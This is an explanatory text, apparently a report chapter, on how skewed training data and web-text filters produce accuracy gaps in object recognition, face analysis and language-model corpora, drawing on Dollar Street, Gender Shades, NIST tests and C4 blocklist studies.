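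Accuracy rose with income even among the 2,221 photographs from India. DeVries and colleagues analyzed these separately because poor households are concentrated in certain countries, so the overall income gap could have been due to differences between countries. A developer could therefore give every country its proper share of the training data and still serve poor families badly if the pictures from each country came mostly from its richer homes.

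### Two collections made outside the web

Dollar Street began at the Swedish foundation Gapminder, which sent photographers into homes for up to a day each, often with a local helper. Some of the homes had no internet access, so a web crawler would not have found pictures posted from them. In *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues released a version for machine learning with 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries. Monthly incomes, which Gapminder estimated from what families reported consuming, ranged from $27 to $19,671. The dataset isn't a representative sample of the world. It has 4,704 photographs from India, 45 from Canada and none from Australia or the rest of Oceania.

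Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven kinds of model that other developers had trained on ImageNet, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. Average accuracy was 18.0 percent for the poorest quarter of homes, 34.1 and 44.7 percent for the next two quarters, and 57.4 percent for the richest. The 39-point gap is far larger than the one DeVries and colleagues found, probably largely because the scoring differed. In the DeVries study, a human annotator could accept any suitable word, whereas here the top five had to include the one ImageNet class that the researchers had matched to each Dollar Street label.

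A cheaper way to collect new pictures is to pay people to photograph their own surroundings. For GeoDE, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 people, spread evenly over six world regions. The images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. They used the photographs to test CLIP, a widely used vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP recognised 85.8 percent of the objects photographed in Europe but 78.7 percent of those photographed in Africa. GeoDE is balanced by region rather than by income, and contributors had to take their pictures with a phone app, so it probably includes few homes as poor as the poorest in Dollar Street. This may be one reason its gaps are smaller than Dollar Street's.

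### Missing countries, unfamiliar objects and English words

To find out whether missing countries cause errors, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced some of a model's ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures from one region at a time, keeping the total number the same. Accuracy improved even on European photographs, probably because all GeoDE pictures share a style. But it improved more on photographs from the same region as the new pictures, so the model also learned something specific to that region.

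A model has to learn, among other things, that the same kind of object can look different from one region to another. CLIP recognised 95 percent of stoves in the Americas but only 67 percent in East Asia, and 88 percent of fences in Europe but about 60 percent in Africa and Southeast Asia. GeoDE's photographs of single- and two-burner stoves come mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. Surroundings also matter. DeVries and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

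The words that collectors search with also affect which pictures they get. According to DeVries and colleagues, the makers of most public image datasets began with a list of English nouns and looked for pictures tagged with them. Such a search misses photographs tagged only in Hindi, and some objects have no English name. When they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. Wording also mattered in collecting GeoDE, whose contributors sent too few pictures of stoves until its makers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Taken literally, that definition excludes the charcoal stoves in some Dollar Street homes.

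For *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues trained two sets of vision-language models at Google DeepMind. They trained one set only on web images with English captions, and the other on images from the whole web, with all other captions machine-translated into English. Because both sets learned from English text, the difference between them comes mostly from the images that filtering for English had removed. On Dollar Street, the English-only models were 32.5 points less accurate for the poorest income group than for the richest. The gap was 27.4 points for the models trained on worldwide images. Filtering for English therefore accounted for about 5 points, and most of the gap had other causes.

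This drawback is easy to overlook because the English-only models did better on the most popular benchmarks. They scored 70.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 68.2 percent for the models trained on pictures from around the world, so a team that chose its training data by ImageNet score would keep the English-only filter.

Some of the measured gap may also come from Dollar Street's labels, which often describe what an object is for. DeVries and colleagues note that "refrigerator" sometimes refers to pots that poorer families use to keep things cool. In a Malawian home with an income of $84 a month, the photograph labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, used AI models to name the object in each picture and found that, on average, 38 percent of the pictures under each label showed something else. A model that answers "pot" when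 the label is "refrigerator" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. If such labels are more common in poorer homes, as the examples suggest, the test has a measurement bias that exaggerates the gap. This does not explain the error on the Nepalese soap, which was labelled correctly.

### What retraining gained

Several teams have tried to close the gaps by training on more varied pictures. The table gives their results in percentage points of accuracy.

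| Change to the training data | Gap measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide images with translated captions instead of English only (Pouget and colleagues) | Richest and poorest income groups, Dollar Street | 32.5 | 27.4 |
| GeoDE pictures in place of most ImageNet pictures (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Europe and Africa, GeoDE | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Last layer retrained on Dollar Street (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023)) | Europe and Africa, Dollar Street | 17.1 | 5.5 |
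| The same retrained model | Europe and Africa, GeoDE | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found that one model reached about 75 percent accuracy in all four income groups after further training on Dollar Street. They put all of a family's pictures in either the training set or the test set, so the test homes were new to the model. But the model had also learned Dollar Street's way of labelling, including the unusual objects it counts as refrigerators, and some of the gain must come from that.

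Tests on a different collection from the one used in training are better evidence. Richards and colleagues used Dollar Street pictures to retrain only the last layer of a model, which turns what the model has detected in a picture into a label. The model's accuracy on GeoDE rose by 11.5 points. Adding GeoDE pictures to ImageNet for training also raised average accuracy on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street from 60 to 69 percent. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36 to 63 percent, but accuracy on dustbins fell from 76 to 68 percent.

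Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on worldwide pictures and then briefly on English-only data matched the English-only models on ImageNet and recognised more of the world's landmarks. The reverse order worked less well, so it is better to include the varied pictures from the start than to add them at the end.

### Progress on the standard tests

General progress in object recognition has not closed these gaps. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards and colleagues compared 98 models, from early image classifiers to large versions of CLIP. For each point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 1.4 points on three harder tests with sketches, artistic renderings and objects in odd positions, but 0.5 on Dollar Street. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for photographs from Europe as for those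 from Africa, and the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

Some of the tripling is to be expected as models improve, because a model that recognises almost nothing fails everywhere and can only have a small gap. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across the regions. But neither larger models nor larger datasets reduced the gap on Dollar Street, and common techniques for making models more robust had little effect.

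### Whether the gap persists

Newer training collections are much larger than ImageNet but still skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three that developers use for vision-language models, two of which come from Common Crawl. They used a language model to infer which country each caption referred to, for captions mentioning any of 20 common things, such as a house or a flag. The United States, Britain and Canada together accounted for 48.0 percent, all of Africa for 3.8 percent and South America for 1.8 percent. South America's share was 26.4 percent in Spanish captions, so the geographic mix again depends heavily on the language of collection.

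In the largest English collection, a country's share closely followed the size of its economy (a correlation of 0.84) and only loosely its number of internet users (0.34), so unequal internet access explains at most part of the differences between countries. These figures cover only the captions that name a place, which are fewer than half. A country's share is also a poor guide to how much a model can learn about it. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less varied, with many mountains and bridges.

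More data of the same kind helps only a little. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. Between the smallest and largest datasets, their largest model's error rate fell from 50.0 to 47.4 percent on Dollar Street and from 6.0 to 4.8 percent on GeoDE. They do report that the largest dataset reduced the differences between groups, unlike the scaling that Richards and colleagues studied. This is possibly because Wang and colleagues did not filter their data by language or quality.

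Nwatu and colleagues found an income gap in both CLIP, from 2021, and SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025. They narrowed it without retraining by searching for pictures using a description of an object's function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", instead of the word "bed". The median gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, but the descriptions made the search less accurate overall. For example, a search for things that clean dishes brought up cooking utensils.

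The most recent evidence comes from *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well vision models will do on unfamiliar data. On a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, the models it ranked higher did better for every income group, but they improved by more percentage points for richer homes. The gap has therefore persisted in the models tested, even though results for poorer homes have improved. Wang and colleagues and Nwatu and colleagues tested models that match pictures with text, so their figures may not hold for the large AI assistants that can also describe photographs.

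A developer building an app for India could have seen from a record of countries that only about 2 percent of ImageNet's traceable pictures came from there. A list of search terms would have shown which languages the collectors had used, in time to add searches in Hindi. Both are much easier to record during collection than to reconstruct later. Shankar and colleagues, for example, could work out where less than a quarter of the pictures in Open Images came from. Basu and colleagues therefore ask dataset makers to record where images come from. But country totals would not have revealed the income gap within India, and a list of search terms would not have shown that a model trained on pictures from some homes can mistake soap in another for cheese. To discover these problems, the developer would have needed photographs from poorer homes and a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's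 accuracy separately for each group.

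## Face analysis and under-represented groups: Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known disaggregated evaluation, tested how well three commercial programs could tell men from women from photographs of their faces, and reported the results for combinations of sex and skin type. This task, sex classification, needs only one photograph. One-to-one matching compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a gallery to identify someone, as when police have a picture of a suspect. Researchers have found gaps between groups in all three tasks, but a gap in one is not evidence of an equal gap in another.

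### Who was in the earlier benchmarks

A collection of celebrity photographs called LFW was long the standard benchmark for face recognition. By one estimate, 77.5 percent of the people in it were male and 83.5 percent were white. A 2014 system reached 97.35 percent accuracy on LFW, but the results were not broken down by race or sex. People who built large face datasets usually selected photographs from the web with a face detector, so faces the detector missed were left out.

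In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition, released the IJB-A benchmark. Its makers wanted geographically diverse faces and avoided using face detectors. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled its 500 people by skin type and found that 79.6 percent had lighter skin. Only 22 people, or 4.4 percent, were women with darker skin. In Adience, a 2014 benchmark for sex classification, 86.2 percent of the people they could label had lighter skin.

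### Building a more balanced test

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament, and because most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones.

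Buolamwini and Gebru coded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and estimate skin cancer risk. It runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker" because a label judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the companies' products did.

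The portraits made an easy test, with cooperative sitters, steady lighting and neutral or smiling faces. Everyday photographs would probably produce more errors.

### What one average hides

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows each group's share of the three datasets and each program's error rate for that group on the new dataset.

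| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of new test | Microsoft error | IBM error | Face++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0 | 6.4 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2 | 44.6 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |

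The overall error is each group's error multiplied by its share of the test set. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3 percent

Darker-skinned women account for 4.4 of those 6.3 points, although they are about a fifth of the people tested. With IJB-A's shares, the same four error rates would average only 2.2 percent. A program that misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five would then appear to be nearly 98 percent accurate. IBM's error would fall from 12.1 to 5.1 percent in the same way. (The Face++ figures do not quite add up. They average 9.2 percent rather than 10.0, probably because the published error for lighter-skinned women is too low.)

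Reporting results only by sex or only by skin type would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 percent for all women and 12.9 percent for everyone with darker skin, but 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women. A combined breakdown like this, often called intersectional, needs a larger or more carefully balanced test set because each further division leaves fewer people in each group. If a program misclassified a fifth of darker-skinned women, it would make only four or five errors on the 22 in IJB-A.

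### How the companies responded

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with 8.66 percent of people overall, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 percent, compared with 6.60 percent overall.

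The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the repairs, although two companies are a small comparison group. Buolamwini and Gebru had made their test set available, so a company could have adjusted its program to those portraits. The results therefore do not show how much the programs improved on other photographs.

### One-to-one matching

NIST's face-matching tests are far larger. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. In a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person, who may then be unable to unlock a phone. In a false positive, it matches photographs of two different people, which could let an impostor in.

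In 2019 NIST reported on tests with 18.27 million images and found differences between demographic groups in most algorithms. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people, and lowest among Eastern Europeans.

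Average accuracy has improved a great deal since then. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, showed current algorithms finding his own face among 12 million others from old photographs taken in shadow or at an angle. But he also reported that a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for Polish men aged 20 to 35 at the same threshold (about 1 in 16,000 pairs). NIST can see such extremes because it reports results for combinations of region, age group and sex. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps persisted in the results NIST published in September 2026.

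### One-to-many search

A false positive in a search can lead to a false accusation. NIST's 2019 study tested searches on 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database and found more false positives for African American women. Not every algorithm showed this disparity, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). A buyer could therefore avoid much of the disparity without giving up accuracy.

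Many algorithms search by comparing the photograph with every face in the gallery. The chance of a false positive then depends on the false match rate and on who is in the gallery:

chance of a false positive ≈ number of similar people in the gallery × false match rate for that group

In an example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. Grother assumes for simplicity that nobody matches anyone from the other group. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then produces a false positive about 20 percent of the time if that person belongs to the first group, and 0.8 percent of the time if they belong to the second.

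A group can therefore be harmed both by being under-represented in the training data and by being over-represented in a police gallery. If the gallery held 40,000 people from the first group instead of 20,000, that group's risk would roughly double with the same algorithm. Some algorithms do not search in this way, so *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's summary of demographic results, warns that searches need separate tests. Grother presented one such test, in which about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false positive, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

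The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches, as of March 2026. It also describes Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the company from doing so for five years, noting that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

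Training data cannot fully explain the arrests. Police systems often return a fixed number of candidates, even when all the match scores are low. If the suspect isn't in the photo database, every candidate is innocent, and an officer has to reject them all to avoid a wrongful arrest. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

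### Training data and other causes

The Gender Shades audit could not establish why the programs failed, because none of the companies said what training data it had used. The best evidence on the cause comes from face matching. In NIST's 2019 study, algorithms developed in China tended to be more accurate on East Asian faces, according to CPO Magazine's *NIST Face Recognition Study Finds That Algorithms Vary Greatly*. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

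O'Toole and her co-authors found the same reversal in an earlier experiment, reported in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the low false-positive rates that most security systems require, the Western combination was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian one on East Asian faces.

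East Asian faces are therefore not inherently harder for software to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that developers train mostly on faces they can easily get, but this is an inference, because NIST doesn't see the training data of the algorithms it tests. Developers in different countries may also use different groups to check and tune their algorithms. A developer's location doesn't reliably predict every kind of error. Face++, which is Chinese, had its best results in Gender Shades for darker-skinned men.

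NIST says that false positives can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data. It also says that they occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and that this happens even with excellent photographs. These explanations are compatible, since which faces an algorithm confuses depends partly on which differences it was trained to detect.

Poor photography is a better explanation for false negatives. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and an underexposed photograph loses detail. NIST lists this among the causes of false negatives, along with overexposure of fair skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. This is measurement bias, because the camera records some faces less accurately than others, and adding more people from the affected group to the training data would not fix poor lighting at a border gate.

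Buolamwini and Gebru examined whether picture quality could explain their results. They separately analyzed the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, consistently lit and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The zero error rate for lighter-skinned women is based on only about 27 portraits, but the one for darker-skinned men is based on about 190. Underexposure would have affected those men too, so it cannot explain the women's errors by itself. It could still have contributed if the program tended to classify unclear faces as male, because most of the resulting errors would then be for women.

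The re-test is stronger evidence that the programs were at fault. Errors fell sharply on the same portraits, so the portraits must have contained enough information for a better program to use. The re-test doesn't show whether the companies improved their data, their training methods or both. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. If so, adding darker-skinned faces without attention to those other features might reduce errors less than the companies hoped.

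### What it costs to collect more faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo published the FairFace dataset in 2021 to try to improve the representation of racial groups using existing photographs. It has 108,501 pictures, mostly from Flickr, in roughly balanced numbers across seven racial groups. Models trained on it performed more evenly across groups than models trained on earlier, mostly white datasets. But paid annotators judged each person's race, sex and age from the picture, and nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission.

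Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) at Sony present FHIBE in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 photographs of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries and regions, and is for testing models rather than training them. Participants learned about the project and its risks before they consented, and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that the photographs also vary in camera, lighting and distance, which should help researchers separate the effects of photography from those of group membership.

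According to Nature Asia (2025), FHIBE set a higher standard for consent and diversity than 27 existing datasets and can reveal a wider range of biases. Using FHIBE, the researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced part of this to a greater variety of hairstyles. This supports Buolamwini and Gebru's suspicion that features other than skin colour also matter.

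Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was difficult and expensive to make, and its size, averaging about 25 people per country, limits what it can test. Fifty women of similar age and ancestry would form only 1,225 pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in 16,000. NIST can measure such rates because it has millions of government photographs, including mugshots and pictures from immigration applications and border crossings, whose subjects did not volunteer for research. The most precise evidence about which groups face recognition serves badly therefore currently comes from data with the weakest consent. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* warns of the opposite failure, that developers with no responsible way to check for bias may decide not to check at all.

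Another objection, which consent does not answer, is that a group may be worse off if software recognises it better. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the technologist Nabil Hassein argued that he had no reason to support technology that would make it easier for the state to watch Black people. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of searches.

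The strength of the objection depends on the task. A traveller at a passport gate wants the software to recognise her, so she benefits from better matching. In a police search, greater accuracy protects innocent people from false matches, but it also makes it easier to identify everyone at a protest. Someone who gives a photograph to a dataset accepts a risk for herself, but the improved software also affects members of her group who never agreed to take part. Balanced data can reduce errors, but only limits on use can address the harm that accurate software makes possible.

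### Recording race and skin type

Any count of groups needs categories, and all the available ones have problems. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided race because people in one racial category can have very different skin tones, and because the categories vary between countries and over time. The Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards lighter skin, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white. NIST uses region of birth, but this does not determine skin tone, and 20.8 percent of the South African politicians in Gender Shades had lighter skin. In FHIBE, people report their own ancestry and can give several answers. This respects how they describe themselves but makes it harder to divide them into separate groups, and the method cannot be used for photographs of people who cannot be contacted.

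A record of IJB-A's makeup by skin type and gender together would have shown users that it included only 22 darker-skinned women, and that a high average score was almost no evidence of accuracy for them. A developer could then have added more people before relying on the benchmark. Similar records from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ would have let outsiders check whether darker-skinned women were also rare in the companies' training data. But these records could not have given the error rates, which came from testing the programs, or shown whether a camera had underexposed someone's face. Their usefulness would also have depended on the categories they used. A dataset could have equal numbers of Black and white people and still include few people with the darkest skin. Even to report those numbers, its makers would have had to ask people their race or guess it from their faces.

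## Filters that decide which web pages are good enough: C4 and its successors

Developers of language models discard most of what a crawler collects. Much of the web consists of menus, privacy policies, computer code, spam and pornography, so developers run the archive through a series of filtering programs. These programs can remove a community's pages even when the crawler found them, much as early face datasets left out faces that a detector missed.

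The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an especially closely studied filtered corpus. Google researchers made it from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive and used it to train the language model T5. They published code for recreating it, but running that code costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released the finished corpus along with two less filtered versions, so that anyone could see what the filters had removed.

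### From a crawl to a corpus

A filter scores each page and applies a rule to that score, as Albalak, Elazar and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The score can be a yes or no, such as whether the page contains a banned word, or a probability. The rule is often a cutoff, and moving it can turn a mild filter into a severe one.

| Step | Example | Assumption |
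|---|---|---|
| Language detection | C4 keeps a page only if a detector is at least 99 percent sure that it is English | A useful page is in one language, and the detector knows every kind of English |
| Word blocklist | C4 drops any page that contains a listed word | A word is offensive whoever uses it and whatever the topic |
| Rules of thumb | C4 drops lines that do not end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences | Good text is prose in full sentences |
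| Quality classifier | GPT-3's filter scores pages by their likeness to Wikipedia, books and popular links | Text unlike these sources is worth less |

Language detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of English than on others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues found in *AboutMe* (2024) that a page can score below the cutoff because it also includes a translation of its text, or because the detector does not recognise its product and place names. Cutoffs also vary widely. For its LLaMA models, Meta used a different detector from C4's and a cutoff of 50 percent.

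C4's blocklist was first made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words while people typed. In C4, a false match removes a whole page instead of a single suggestion. The list includes slurs and "porn", but also "sex", which appears on many medical and legal pages.

Rules of thumb meant to remove boilerplate also remove other text that is not continuous prose. The rules for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, require a page to contain common words such as "the" and "of", and they limit symbols and repetition. Pages that are mostly pictures with short captions tend to fail.

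C4 has no quality classifier, but many later corpora do. To train one, developers gather examples of text they consider good and a random sample of web pages, and a program learns which words and phrases distinguish the two. It then scores new pages by how closely they resemble the good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples were Wikipedia, books and pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. Applying this filter and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

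The three versions of C4 show how much the filters removed. Of 1.1 billion pages that a detector identified as English, 395 million remained after every filter but the blocklist had been applied, and 365 million remained after the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8 percent of the pages that reached it but 21 percent of the text, because the discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. A long page has more chances to include a listed word, so the blocklist tends to penalise long pages whatever their subject.

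The filters also let through text that their makers probably did not have in mind. The largest source in C4 is Google Patents, and more than a tenth of the patents from it come from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Many of these are probably machine translations, which would pass the filters easily because patents consist of long, punctuated sentences.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

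Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages that the blocklist had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

C4's filtering was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. The remaining pages, which made up most of the sample, were the kind that C4's makers wanted to exclude.

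Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same classifier. They use the term African American Language for a variety of English with its own grammar, which many African Americans speak, though not all. It allows sentences such as "he be driving", for something he does habitually. Their counts before and after the blocklist were:

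pages classed as African American Language: 447,032 → 280,604, a fall of 37 percent

all pages: 395 million → 365 million, a fall of 8 percent

The blocklist therefore removed these pages at almost five times the overall rate. But they were already rare, making up only about one page in 880 before the blocklist and one in 1,300 afterwards. Most of the scarcity came from what people publish, what the crawler reaches and what the other filters discard.

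The classifier is also often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to check a sample of the texts. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts where the classifier's confidence was lowest, but in 23 percent of those where it was highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 37 percent estimate of the loss is therefore too high if such lists contain more blocklisted words than ordinary writing in the dialect, and too low if they contain fewer. A second program, which looks for grammatical constructions instead of vocabulary, found that all the dialect's features became less frequent after the blocklist was applied. This supports the direction of the result but not its exact size.

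Restoring the removed pages would not be enough to represent the dialect well. The annotators judged that about half of the C4 texts with dialect features were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The annotators also thought that some of the text the blocklist removed reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which texts did.

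Newer filters have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that use trained models to judge language, toxicity or quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using formal writing as the standard does not always bias a filter against the dialect. However, the test texts were selected with the same unreliable classifier, and some of the 13 filters may be reacting to lists of song titles rather than to dialect.

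### Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and news

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined whose writing a quality classifier scores highly. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers. They used each school's address to roughly estimate the wealth and education of the people around it.

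Schools scored higher if they were larger or public, or if they were in areas that were more urban, had more graduates or had more expensive homes. For two schools of the same size and type, the estimated difference in average score, in percentage points, is:

difference = 6.9 × (difference in urban share) + 5.9 × (difference in share of adults with degrees) + 1.0 × (number of times home values double)

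Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. The first school's articles would score about 11 points higher on average (6.9 × 1 + 5.9 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 2). Each factor has a modest effect alone, and all the measured characteristics together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

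An article's subject affects its score more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison of schools did not adjust for subject, so part of the link with wealth may come from what students in different places choose to write about. The sample also covers only schools that used one website template, which probably leaves out the poorest and richest schools.

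The filter's scores had little relation to other measures of text quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. An essay about advertising was much more likely to pass than one about travelling in a group.

Lucy and colleagues examined a far wider range of authors. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the site's subject, its location and, for individuals, their occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five filters scored pages by their similarity to chosen sources, one applied Gopher's rules, and four detected English.

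The quality classifiers largely filtered pages by subject. A version of GPT-3's filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. A classifier trained on links from Reddit, set to keep only the highest-scoring tenth, kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured the pages of sopranos, conductors and composers. Gopher's rules removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages but 16 percent of counsellors', probably because jewellery sites rely more on pictures.

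The filters did not consistently favour the powerful. Pages from people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but organisations scored worse than individuals on almost every filter. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. A country's scores did not depend significantly on the size of its economy.

Location mattered most in language detection. CLD2, the detector behind Common Crawl's language statistics, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another English detector. Many of the Asian sites sold equipment, a subject that scored poorly everywhere, but Asia still had the lowest scores on all four detectors after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject and length. They tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several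 in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

### Mentions of gender and region

A filter can also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for harmful content on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group that each filter flagged.

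| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT, an abuse classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated these figures on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the figures are not shares of the web that the filters would remove. In that case each column should add up to at least 100 percent, but the cisgender column adds up to 77. The base is therefore unclear, and the rates are useful mainly for comparing groups.

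Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters over-flag marginalised groups in general, but the table clearly supports this only for the C4 blocklist. The two classifiers treated transgender and cisgender mentions almost alike, and the slur list flagged transgender mentions less often. The study's three guardrails, programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. The same topics may therefore be filtered again after training.

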